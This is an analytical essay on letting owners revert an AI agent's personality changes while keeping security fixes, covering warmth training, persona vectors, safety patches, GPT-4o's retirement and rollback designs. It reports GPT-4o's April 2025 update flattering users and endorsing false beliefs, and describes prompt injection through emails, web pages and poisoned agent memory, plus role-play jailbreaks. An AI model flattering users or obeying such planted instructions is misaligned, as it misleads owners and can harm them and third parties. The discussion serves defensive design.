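The warmer models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their scores on general knowledge and mathematics also held up, apart from one small model's drop on a knowledge test. Yet they made more mistakes on questions where mistakes matter:

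| Test | Increase in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical questions | 8.6 percentage points |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.2 points |
| General facts | 4.9 points |

When the user mentioned a false belief, the warmer models had an error rate 11 points higher than the originals, largely because they agreed with the belief. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above most of these averages.

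As a check, the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style. Those models did nearly as well as the originals or better, which suggests that the warmth, rather than fine-tuning itself, caused the damage.

An agent's manner can change without weakening its refusals, which is good evidence that the two can be separated. But if an owner gets her old, friendlier agent back, it may be more likely to agree with her when she is wrong. That is also a security problem if her false belief came from a fraudster's email.

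Written instructions are a gentler method than changing a model's weights. When Ibrahim and colleagues only instructed two of the original models to be warm, errors rose by a smaller amount and less consistently. But when the question included a false belief, errors still rose by as much as 12 points in one model and 14 in the other. Anyone can also delete the instructions to get the original model back.

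### Persona vectors

Persona vectors change a model's character while it runs, without retraining it. Researchers working with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced them in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains the method. A developer describes a trait such as warmth in ordinary words. The model then produces some answers that show the trait and some that don't, and a program records its internal activity during both:

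persona vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it.

To use the vector, the developer adds a multiple of it to the model's activity as the model writes:

new activity = old activity + α × persona vector.

A positive α strengthens the trait, a negative one weakens it, and zero restores the original model exactly. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the 2025 study also found that the vectors could predict and control the personality changes caused by narrow fine-tuning. Before releasing an update, a maker could therefore measure how far it had shifted the agent's character.

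*PERSONA* (2026) found that each of its vectors raised the intended trait steadily as α increased, although traits the model already had, such as dependability, had little room to rise. Tests with several traits at once supported treating the vectors as independent. However, this independence is only between personality traits, and doesn't establish that adding warmth leaves an agent's resistance to hidden instructions unchanged. Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature also became active when users tried to get round a model's safety rules by giving it a character to play, so character and security overlap in places.

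*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) shows both the promise and the limits of correcting a model with a steering vector. The researchers fine-tuned a large Llama model on risky financial advice, then tested two ways of correcting it with an honesty vector taken from the original model.

| Version of the model | Misaligned answers | Score on an honesty test |
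|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 56.3% |
| After risky financial training | 40.7% | 46.2% |
| Corrected, first method | 24.2% | 79.4% |
| Corrected, second method | 20.8% | 74.6% |

The vector made the model more honest than it had been at the start, but about half of the broader damage remained.

An owner would want the same vector to keep working after each security update, and some evidence suggests it might. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors taken early in a model's pretraining could still steer the finished model, and the honesty vector in the Llama experiment survived the risky fine-tuning. But *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) leaves open whether findings about a model's traits carry over to other models or survive fine-tuning. It also argues against treating the vectors as simple sliders, because traits can interfere with each other.

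A related method stores the personality in the weights. A developer fine-tunes one copy of a model for a personality, subtracts the original weights and adds the difference to another copy. *Personality Vector* (2025) examined the internal activity of models changed this way and concluded that the method could adjust personality without disrupting general reasoning. This is only indirect support for separating values from security fixes, because general reasoning is not the same as resistance to attack.

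Both methods need access to the model's internals. Someone who runs a model on her own computer has that access, while a customer of a hosted service can only use the controls the company offers.

### New defences on an old model

The opposite approach keeps the old weights and adds a fix. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety patch for customers waiting for the next major version of a model. The patch consists of 50 lists of numbers, which are placed before everything the model reads and processed like words. Training adjusts these numbers while the model's own weights stay fixed.

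Training the patch requires a second, safer model. The patch is trained first to make the old model reproduce the safer model's answers, then to make it prefer those answers to its own. For Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, the patch increases the number of weights by 0.003%. It cut toxic language by 69%, compared with 73% for an adapter about 200 times as large.

Arif and colleagues also tested the patches on three models that complied too readily with harmful requests. On 320 such requests, the patched models resisted about as well as the safer models they had learned from. The same program, Llama Guard 3, both selected the training examples and judged the results, which weakens the test.

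Several patches don't combine easily. On Llama-2-7B, the researchers tried to fix toxic language and gender bias together:

| Patch | Toxic rate | Gender-bias score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.66 |
| Toxic language only | 43% | 0.70 |
| Two separately trained patches, averaged | 100% | 0.60 |
| Second patch trained behind the first | 83% | 0.15 |
| One patch trained on both problems in turn | 58% | 0.03 |

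Averaging two working patches completely undid the toxicity fix, and even the best combination lost some of it. Placing the patches one after another left a toxic rate of 83%, so the paper's conclusion that patches can simply be combined this way is too optimistic. A maker who finds a new flaw every month would have to retrain the whole patch each time and check that the earlier fixes still worked.

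Whoever controls the model's input can also easily remove a patch of this kind by leaving it out. This helps an owner when a patch causes trouble, but it helps an intruder just as much. The agent would need to check at start-up that the current patch is in place, as a phone checks its software.

Filters avoid most of these problems because they run outside the model. Llama Guard 3, which Arif and colleagues used as a judge, is a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe. A maker could add a current filter to last year's model without changing the model's weights. But a filter that looks only at the text may miss a hidden instruction that asks for something ordinary. For example, a request to forward an invoice can read the same whether it came from the owner or from a stranger committing fraud.

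Tool permissions can limit the damage in that case. If the agent can't send money to a new account until the owner confirms it on her phone, that limit applies whether the model is old or new, and no matter whose instructions it is following, but she has to confirm more things herself.

### What an old model lacks

An owner who runs an old model gives up whatever protection the newer one has gained. In Arif and colleagues' tests, for example, attackers who could adjust their requests after each failure broke the unpatched models completely, while the patched models resisted them as well as the safer reference models did.

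The models were small, and the researchers had built the safer ones for this experiment. Successive commercial releases might differ by much less, or by more. The tests covered harmful requests from the user, whereas an agent that reads its owner's email has to resist instructions from strangers.

OpenAI says that it retires older models as it launches "safer and more capable" ones, but its list of retirements includes no safety figures. A useful test for an owner choosing between two versions would subject both to the same attacks, including hidden instructions, with the current filters and permissions switched on. If they performed similarly, the maker would have little security reason to refuse the older one.

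### The flattering update of April 2025

GPT-4o is a practical example of a change in a model's character that had to be undone. OpenAI released the model in May 2024 and then made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. Another update, which reached all ChatGPT users by 25 April 2025, caused the model to flatter users, endorse their doubts, encourage their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

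The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. The usual tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that decision wrong.

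OpenAI changed two parts of the system to undo the update. Late on Sunday 27 April it altered the model's written instructions, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Restoring the whole model also removed the update's other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data. This loss was probably small after only a few days, but it would have grown with every week OpenAI waited.

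OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it had not announced it in advance. Users could complain, but only OpenAI could restore the old version, and it did so for everyone at once.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users found the new model cold. On 8 August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o while the company watched how many did (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that the model returned to the standard menu the following week, for paying customers only, with a promise of "plenty of notice" before any future removal. Altman admitted that OpenAI had botched the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

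The attachment was often personal. The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*, which draws on a report in *Wired*, describes an analysis by Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University of nearly 1,500 posts from the week the model disappeared. In over 33% of the posts, users called the chatbot more than a tool, and in 22% they described it as a companion. People who post about a loss are not typical users, so these shares are weak evidence about customers in general.

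On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave users 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models now had the warmth people had asked for, with settings for tone and enthusiasm. OpenAI was trying to preserve the model's manner without keeping the model itself, but a petition to keep GPT-4o still gathered over 20,000 signatures. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1, one of the two models it said it had shaped with the feedback about warmth, on 11 March, less than a month after GPT-4o, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

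OpenAI said the retirement would let it focus on the models most people use, and did not mention security. Developers could still use other versions of GPT-4o through the API, which connects their own programs to OpenAI's models. The company evidently thought those versions were safe enough to keep selling.

Even so, the API did not fully replace what users had lost. The name GPT-4o covered several models with different styles, and people were attached to chatgpt-4o-latest, the version tuned for conversation. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that this version was due to leave the API on 16 February, while the others, which fans considered less communicative, would stay.

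There may also be a safety argument that OpenAI did not make. Users missed GPT-4o's warmth, but Ibrahim and colleagues found that training the model to be warmer made it less accurate and more likely to agree with false beliefs. The warmth some users wanted back may have been partly the fault that OpenAI had tried to correct in April 2025. If so, no patch could restore that warmth without also restoring the fault.

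### What remained available in November 2026

Access to old models depends on what kind of customer someone is.

| Period | Who could return to an older GPT-4o or keep using it |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI, on behalf of all users |
| August 2025 to 13 February 2026 | Paying ChatGPT customers |
| 13 February 2026 to 14 January 2027 | Developers, with the versions left in the API |
| After 14 January 2027 | Possibly customers who arrange dedicated capacity |

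The choice of older OpenAI models has kept shrinking. Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era* that OpenAI switched off old versions of GPT-4 and o1 in the API on 23 October. The first GPT-4o version, from May 2024, was due to end the same day. As of 18 November, two later versions of GPT-4o were still running but were due to close on 14 January 2027. GPT-5 and o3 will close earlier, on 11 December 2026.

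OpenAI announced the January date on 14 October, three months ahead. Its policy promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less, and OpenAI gave no reason for the shorter period. Customers' fine-tuned models shut down with their base model, so a company that has fine-tuned GPT-4o to reflect its preferred values will lose that version too.

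Organisations have somewhat more choice than individuals. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says that companies and universities can turn on selected older models for a limited transition period. GPT-4o is no longer among them. Some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by buying dedicated capacity, but they have to ask OpenAI's sales team.

Users of hosted models are worse off than iPhone owners when a company withdraws an old version. Phones already running a version of iOS keep working after Apple stops signing it, but when OpenAI shuts down a model, everyone without a special arrangement loses access, even if they wanted to keep using it.

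Some users therefore want their own copy of the model. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese report on the campaign to save GPT-4o, describes a proposal from 7 October that OpenAI publish the model's weights as an archive, without the training data or methods. Users could then run the model for as long as they had suitable computers. OpenAI could no longer withdraw it or make anyone install a fix, and anyone with a copy could train away its refusals, perhaps unintentionally.

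## How a personal AI agent could revert a value change

GPT-4o's users could get its old manner back only by getting the whole old model back. An agent's supplier could avoid this problem by planning for reversals from the start, and phones and PCs already contain most of the mechanisms this would require. The design described here is hypothetical, though researchers have tested several of its parts separately, mostly for other purposes.

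### Two version numbers

Every release of the agent would carry two numbers. The value version, V, identifies its value settings. The security level, S, works like a security counter. The owner may choose any value version, and her device checks only the security level.

Ban recommends a separate counter for each piece of software that a maker can update independently. An agent has several such pieces, including the model's weights, the filters and the tool permissions. With a single number, a supplier could put a new filter in front of old, vulnerable weights and call the result S9. The agent should therefore follow the rule that the Android Open Source Project applies to a phone's partitions, and start only if

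level(c) ≥ minimum(c) for every security component c.

"S9" is then shorthand for a set of levels, such as weights at 4, filters at 9 and permissions at 6. The rule doesn't include the value version, so returning to an older value version is not in itself a reason to refuse.

The supplier also has to decide what to sign. If it signs value settings and security components separately, an owner can combine any of them, including untested pairs. If it signs only complete pairs, it can test each one first, but it can also block an old value version by never pairing it with the newest security fixes. As a compromise, the supplier could sign the parts separately and publish a signed list of tested pairs. An untested pair would still run, but without access to the owner's accounts.

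### Going back from V4 to V3

Suppose an agent runs V3 at S7. An update installs V4 and S9, and after a trial period the minimum rises to S9. The owner finds V4 cold and wants V3 back. Her device must refuse the old release, V3 at S7, because S7 lacks the latest fixes. It could accept V3 at S9, but the supplier may never have built that combination.

Building it is fairly easy if V3 consists of written instructions or an adapter. The reversal then takes four steps:

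1. The updater combines V3's instructions or adapter with the security components at S9.
2. The supplier runs the same attacks against V3/S9 and V4/S9, including instructions hidden in emails and web pages, and tells the owner if V3/S9 does worse.
3. The agent runs V3/S9 on trial and keeps V4/S9 in a second slot.
4. The owner confirms V3/S9 or returns to V4/S9.

On a phone, a long trial is risky because the old slot still has the vulnerabilities that the update fixed. The agent's slots are both at S9, so its trial could last for months, and an owner who notices a problem in the third week could still revert the change.

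Old adapters take up little storage. *Heirloom* (2026), which deals with moving a phone's personalised model to a new base model, gives the example of a 35-megabyte adapter for a model with 1.7 billion weights. But S9 may include new weights, and an adapter trained on one model normally can't be used on another without retraining, as *Cross-LoRA* (2025) points out. In one of *Heirloom*'s upgrades, the new model numbered the pieces of words differently and had fewer layers, most of them of a different kind, so the old adapter no longer matched the model's structure.

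If S9 is only a further-trained version of the same model, the old adapter still attaches, but it may not work as well. *ReLoRA* (2026) attached an adapter made for Llama 3.1 8B to several later versions of that model, and every combination performed worse than the original. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) is more encouraging. It took the full difference between an old model and its fine-tuned copy and added it to a newer model:

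new model with old tuning = new model + (old tuned model − old model).

The result often did about as well as a new model fine-tuned in the usual way. Both papers measured task performance, so a supplier would still have to check that V3's manner and S9's defences were intact.

### When V3 exists only in old weights

If training put V3's character directly into the weights at S7, there is no file to move. The supplier could instead train V3's traits into the current weights. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method, using written principles and text in which the models reflected on themselves. It was used to train 11 personas, including a humorous, a deeply caring and a malevolent one, into three open-weight models. The paper reports that this shaped the models' character better than instructions or steering did, with little or no effect on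 general capabilities.

The old model could help by supplying examples of how V3 answers. *Heirloom* likewise has the new model learn from the old personal one. But those examples could also teach the new model S7's weaknesses, so the supplier would have to leave out any in which the old model obeyed a hidden instruction. Even harmless training can weaken a model's refusals, so the retrained model has to pass the security tests again, because good scores for general capability don't show that it is still at S9.

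The owner would get an imitation of V3. An honest supplier would give it a new version number, so that she doesn't mistake it for the original.

If the imitation disappoints her, she could run the real V3 at S7 without credentials, payments or outside tools. Her device could enforce this by protecting her passwords with version-bound keys. She could still talk to the old agent and have it draft letters, but she would have to send them herself. If an email she pastes in contains a hidden instruction, the agent could do little more than give her a bad answer.

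The old agent should also work on a copy of her memory file and never write to the original. Otherwise a stranger's text could lead the old agent to save a harmful note there, which the current agent would later read while it has access to her bank details.

### How many combinations to test

A supplier with k value versions and n security levels must support k × n combinations. For six value versions and 12 security levels, that is 72 combinations. If the supplier supports only the newest security level, the number falls to k, or six in this example.

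Every new security level still needs six tests, one for each value version. But when somebody discovers a new attack, the supplier has to retest only six combinations instead of 72. A level's filters, permissions and weights also have to move up together, because letting owners choose them separately would multiply the number of combinations again.

The supplier can't let k grow forever either. It might keep the last value version of each generation, plus any that many people still use. Some owners would eventually lose a version they liked, and the supplier should tell them it was dropped because of cost instead of citing security.

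### When the value change is the security fix

Suppose V3 carries out reasonable requests from people who email the owner, such as sending a file to a colleague who asks for it, while V4 acts only on the owner's own instructions. The owner may find V4 tiresome, but an attacker would exploit V3's willingness to help strangers. Because that behaviour is itself the weakness, no one can build a V3/S9 that keeps the behaviour and removes the weakness.

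Flattery is harder to classify. It is usually a matter of taste, but Ibrahim and colleagues found in experiments that training models for warmth made them more likely to agree with false beliefs. If the owner believes a forged invoice is real, V3 may agree with her and pay it.

Somebody has to decide whether such a change belongs to V or to S. The supplier sees attacks on all its customers and can recognise a pattern that one owner can't. It can also point out that a gullible agent can harm people other than its owner. If the agent forwards private messages from the owner's friend to a stranger, the owner's consent to that risk doesn't cover the friend.

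The owner can reply that the supplier, like a phone maker, may have reasons other than security for calling a change a security fix. She also bears most of the risk. How an assistant should speak to her is a personal question, and she has as much right to answer it as a company does.

An outside tester could settle part of the dispute by running the same attacks against V3 and V4, both with S9's filters and permissions. If 20% succeed against V3 and 2% against V4, the change is a security fix, whatever its purpose was. If the figures are 3% and 2%, the supplier has little reason to block V3. Someone would still have to decide how large a difference justifies blocking V3, and the test would cover only known attacks.

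The supplier could sensibly set the minimum the agent must meet when a rollback would mainly endanger other people, and leave the decision to the owner, after a plain warning, when it would mainly endanger her. The supplier would then mostly control rollbacks that could make the agent obey strangers, and the owner would mostly control those that could make it flatter her.

The supplier has a serious objection to letting a user restore a flattering agent. Flattery affects the judgement of the person deciding whether to keep the agent, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025 urged some users to act on impulse. But a company could use the same argument to overrule almost any preference, so it should need evidence that the particular version causes harm.

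The owner can often get part of what she wants without going back to V3. She could give V4 a list of colleagues whose requests for ordinary files it may fulfill. A separate program could show her the name on the receiving account before she confirms a payment. It would then matter less whether the agent agrees with her.

### Protecting the request

Even a reversal that keeps S9 can help an attacker if the agent is easier to persuade under V3, so attackers have a reason to target the reversal request.

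The request to revert a value change should come from a settings screen outside the agent, where the owner proves her identity with a passcode or fingerprint. The agent must not make the request itself, because strangers can influence what it reads and remembers. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) cites earlier work in which malicious web pages led agents to store hostile instructions that changed the agents' behaviour when recalled later. A reversal request found in the agent's memory is thus no more trustworthy than one on a web page. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) adds that existing defences against hidden instructions only partly stop such attacks. For the same reason, the agent must not be able to cancel a reversal the owner has confirmed.

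The screen should list the versions by name and date. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores past versions of an agent's memory and tries to identify which one a person means by a request such as "undo the update about Paris". On a benchmark of long conversations, it picked the right version 20.5% of the time, and its five best guesses included the right one 38.9% of the time. A value reversal would involve far fewer versions, but with a list the owner can choose one directly and the agent doesn't have to guess.

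Delaying the rollback, perhaps by a day, would protect an owner whose partner or colleague knows her passcode. The system should notify all her devices and let her cancel. It shouldn't send the notice only to an inbox the agent manages, since a compromised agent could delete the notice. V4 would keep running during the delay, so she also needs a pause button that stops the agent at once.

### Allowing a rollback without allowing a downgrade attack

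The device needs a trustworthy record of the minimum levels and of the versions the supplier has withdrawn. Researchers have worked on this problem for programs that run in isolated areas such as Intel's SGX enclaves. These programs save their files on an ordinary disk, where an attacker can replace them with older copies.

The usual remedy is a hardware counter like those on small devices, except that it increases with every save. The program signs a hash of its saved state together with the counter value, and later loads that state only if the signature covers the counter's current value.

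*ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to prevent rollback using several machines that keep track of one another's latest state. An attacker can defeat it only by resetting all of them, and it performs much better than storing a counter in one machine's permanent memory. An owner's phone, laptop and home server could perhaps do the same for her agent, though a burglar might steal all three and reset them.

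According to *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025), ROTE and a later system, Nimble, allow only forward steps. Such systems treat every rollback as an attack, even when an administrator needs one to recover from a faulty release. Burke and colleagues' system, Rebound, permits authorised rollbacks by recording each one as a new step forward.

Suppose the agent's record has V3 at counter 40 and V4 at counter 41. If the owner reverts to V3, Rebound's method would add an entry at counter 42 that contains V3's hash and notes that it came from entry 40. An attacker who restores the original file from counter 40 fails, because the device now requires counter 42.

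The method withdraws a compromised version by adding an entry that makes it ineligible, rather than by deleting it. One signature covers the versions, the withdrawals and the log of who did what. If the withdrawals were signed separately, an attacker could present an old list from before the withdrawal, and its signature would still be valid. For the agent, the release V3/S7 would be ineligible, but V3's value settings could still be used with S9.

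In tests on a system for releasing software, Rebound added less than a second to simple jobs and less than 5% to complex ones. It doesn't stop a dishonest person who has permission to order a rollback, but that person can't hide the rollback afterwards. Burke and colleagues don't address who sets the policy on eligible versions, which for an agent is a harder problem than the cryptography.

### What V4 wrote in the agent's memory

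By the time the owner returns the agent to V3, V4 may have written weeks of notes. Some are facts, such as her new address. Others are V4's conclusions, such as "she wants short answers". If V3 reads those conclusions, it may behave like V4.

Telling the agent to ignore the newer notes hardly works. Su and colleagues tested this by asking models to answer questions as if later conversations had never happened. The scores below are for Llama 3.1 8B, where 100% is a perfect match with the correct answers.

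| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Tell the model to ignore later memory | 2.3% |
| Give it the whole history with the same instruction | 19.3% |
| Search the memory for relevant passages | 28.9% |
| Restore the earlier memory | 36.1% |

Restoring the memory worked best, although the model was small and 36.1% is still a poor score.

Marking notes as invalid isn't enough either. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested five agent memory systems by storing an old policy and its replacement in each, then asking an ordinary question. Two systems returned both policies, though one did so only with non-default settings. Both systems ranked the old policy above the new one in every scenario, and agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. In one scenario, the old policy let a single operator transfer up to $1,000,000. Shen and colleagues recommend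 checking whether a note is still valid each time an agent tries to read it, and withholding it if it isn't.

Restoring the whole memory to the day before V4 would avoid stale notes, but the agent would forget the new address. It could also bring back a harmful note that the supplier or the owner had since removed, which would amount to a downgrade attack on the memory. ChronoMem also discards the later versions after a rollback, so the owner cannot return to them.

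A better approach is to label every note with its source, the value version that wrote it and the security level at the time. After the reversal, the agent keeps facts that the owner gave it, but doesn't use conclusions it drew under V4 until she has reviewed them. It also rechecks notes it wrote before the latest security fixes. This sorting can miss attacks that use several notes, each of which looks harmless until the agent reads them together. *MemPoison* (2026) describes such attacks and concludes that a defence has to track where notes came from for as long as the notes exist.

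### Payments that a restored agent repeats

Many agent programs can save a checkpoint, a copy of their state during a task, and return to it after a failure. If a supplier used checkpoints to undo a value change, the agent could repeat actions it had already taken, because restoring a checkpoint also resets its tasks and its record of what it has done.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends $500 to Bob, then contacts a service he controls for a receipt. Bob makes the service return a faulty answer that crashes the agent. The agent restarts from a checkpoint saved before the payment and pays again. Banks can normally spot a repeated request by its reference number, but the language model writes a new number the second time, so Bob receives $1,000. In a simulation, all ten restored agents paid twice, while none of ten agents did so without a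 restore.

An agent restored to the moment after a manager granted a one-time approval also gets that approval back, with no record of having used it. Both attempts to reuse an approval succeeded when the server checked only the signature, but failed when the server kept a list of used approvals.

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied restoration more broadly, with 1,735 runs on five agent systems. The checkpoint lacked something that affected later steps in about two-thirds of the runs, and the restored agent took a different course from the original, also in about two-thirds. Untracked or repeatable outside actions appeared in only 2.3%, mainly because most of the test tasks used local files and databases. A personal agent that pays bills and sends messages would face that problem far more often.

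Saving a checkpoint at a better moment doesn't prevent recovery errors. Wu and colleagues built 96 tasks involving payments, messages and similar actions, and made each agent fail between taking an action and recording it. When the agent acted first, recovery went wrong in 90 tasks, usually because the agent repeated the action. When it recorded first, recovery went wrong in 93, because the agent could skip an action it had never taken.

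The agent therefore needs a record of its actions outside anything that a rollback restores. *AgentRewind* (2026) applies part of this idea. It restores an agent and its working environment together but keeps information from earlier attempts. It can't restore a bank's records. Zheng and colleagues propose a program that checks each outside action after a restore. If the agent tries to repeat a payment, the program returns the old result without paying again. If it tries something different, the program blocks the action until someone approves a new course. They haven't built the program yet, and the language model it would use to compare actions could make mistakes.

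A change of values doesn't require a checkpoint at all. The supplier can replace V4's settings and leave most of the agent's state alone:

| Part of the agent | After the return from V4 to V3 |
|---|---|
| Value settings | Go back to V3 |
| Security components | Stay at S9 |
| Facts from the owner | Stay |
| V4's conclusions about her | Wait for her review |
| Record of payments and messages | Stays complete |
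| Used approvals | Stay used |
| Unfinished tasks | Stop until she restarts them |

Unfinished tasks should stop because V4 planned them and V3 might interpret the plans differently. For example, V3 might treat a suggested purchase as one the owner had already agreed to.

### Who can enforce the rules

If the agent runs on the owner's own computer, the hardware can check the agent's signed files at each start and deny software below S9 access to her passwords. She can store V3 for as long as she likes. But an owner with full control of the computer can switch the checks off.

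Most people use models that run on the supplier's servers. A thief with the owner's phone can't install an old model on those servers, so an attacker has to take over her account or a staff account at the supplier. But she can't see which model weights the supplier is running, so she has to trust it to honor the two version numbers. The supplier can also shut V3 down, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

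Trusted hardware could let owners check part of the supplier's promise. In Burke and colleagues' design, outsiders use remote attestation to confirm which program controls the versions, then check its log against the latest signed record. A supplier could use the same method to show an owner that V3/S9 is running and that nobody has secretly rolled it back. Obliging the supplier to keep offering V3 would still take a contract or a law.

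In a third arrangement, the model runs on the supplier's servers and the owner's passwords are stored on her phone. The phone asks her to confirm each payment and releases a password only if the server proves that the agent is at S9.

| | Local agent | Hosted agent | Hosted agent with passwords on her phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces the minimum security level | Her device | The supplier | Her phone, for anything that needs a password |
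| Who can bring V3 back | The owner, if she has a copy | The supplier | The supplier |
| Who can withdraw V3 | The owner | The supplier | The supplier |

Under the third arrangement, she still can't choose the model's values without the supplier's help, but she can block a version she doesn't trust, including a new one, from using her accounts.
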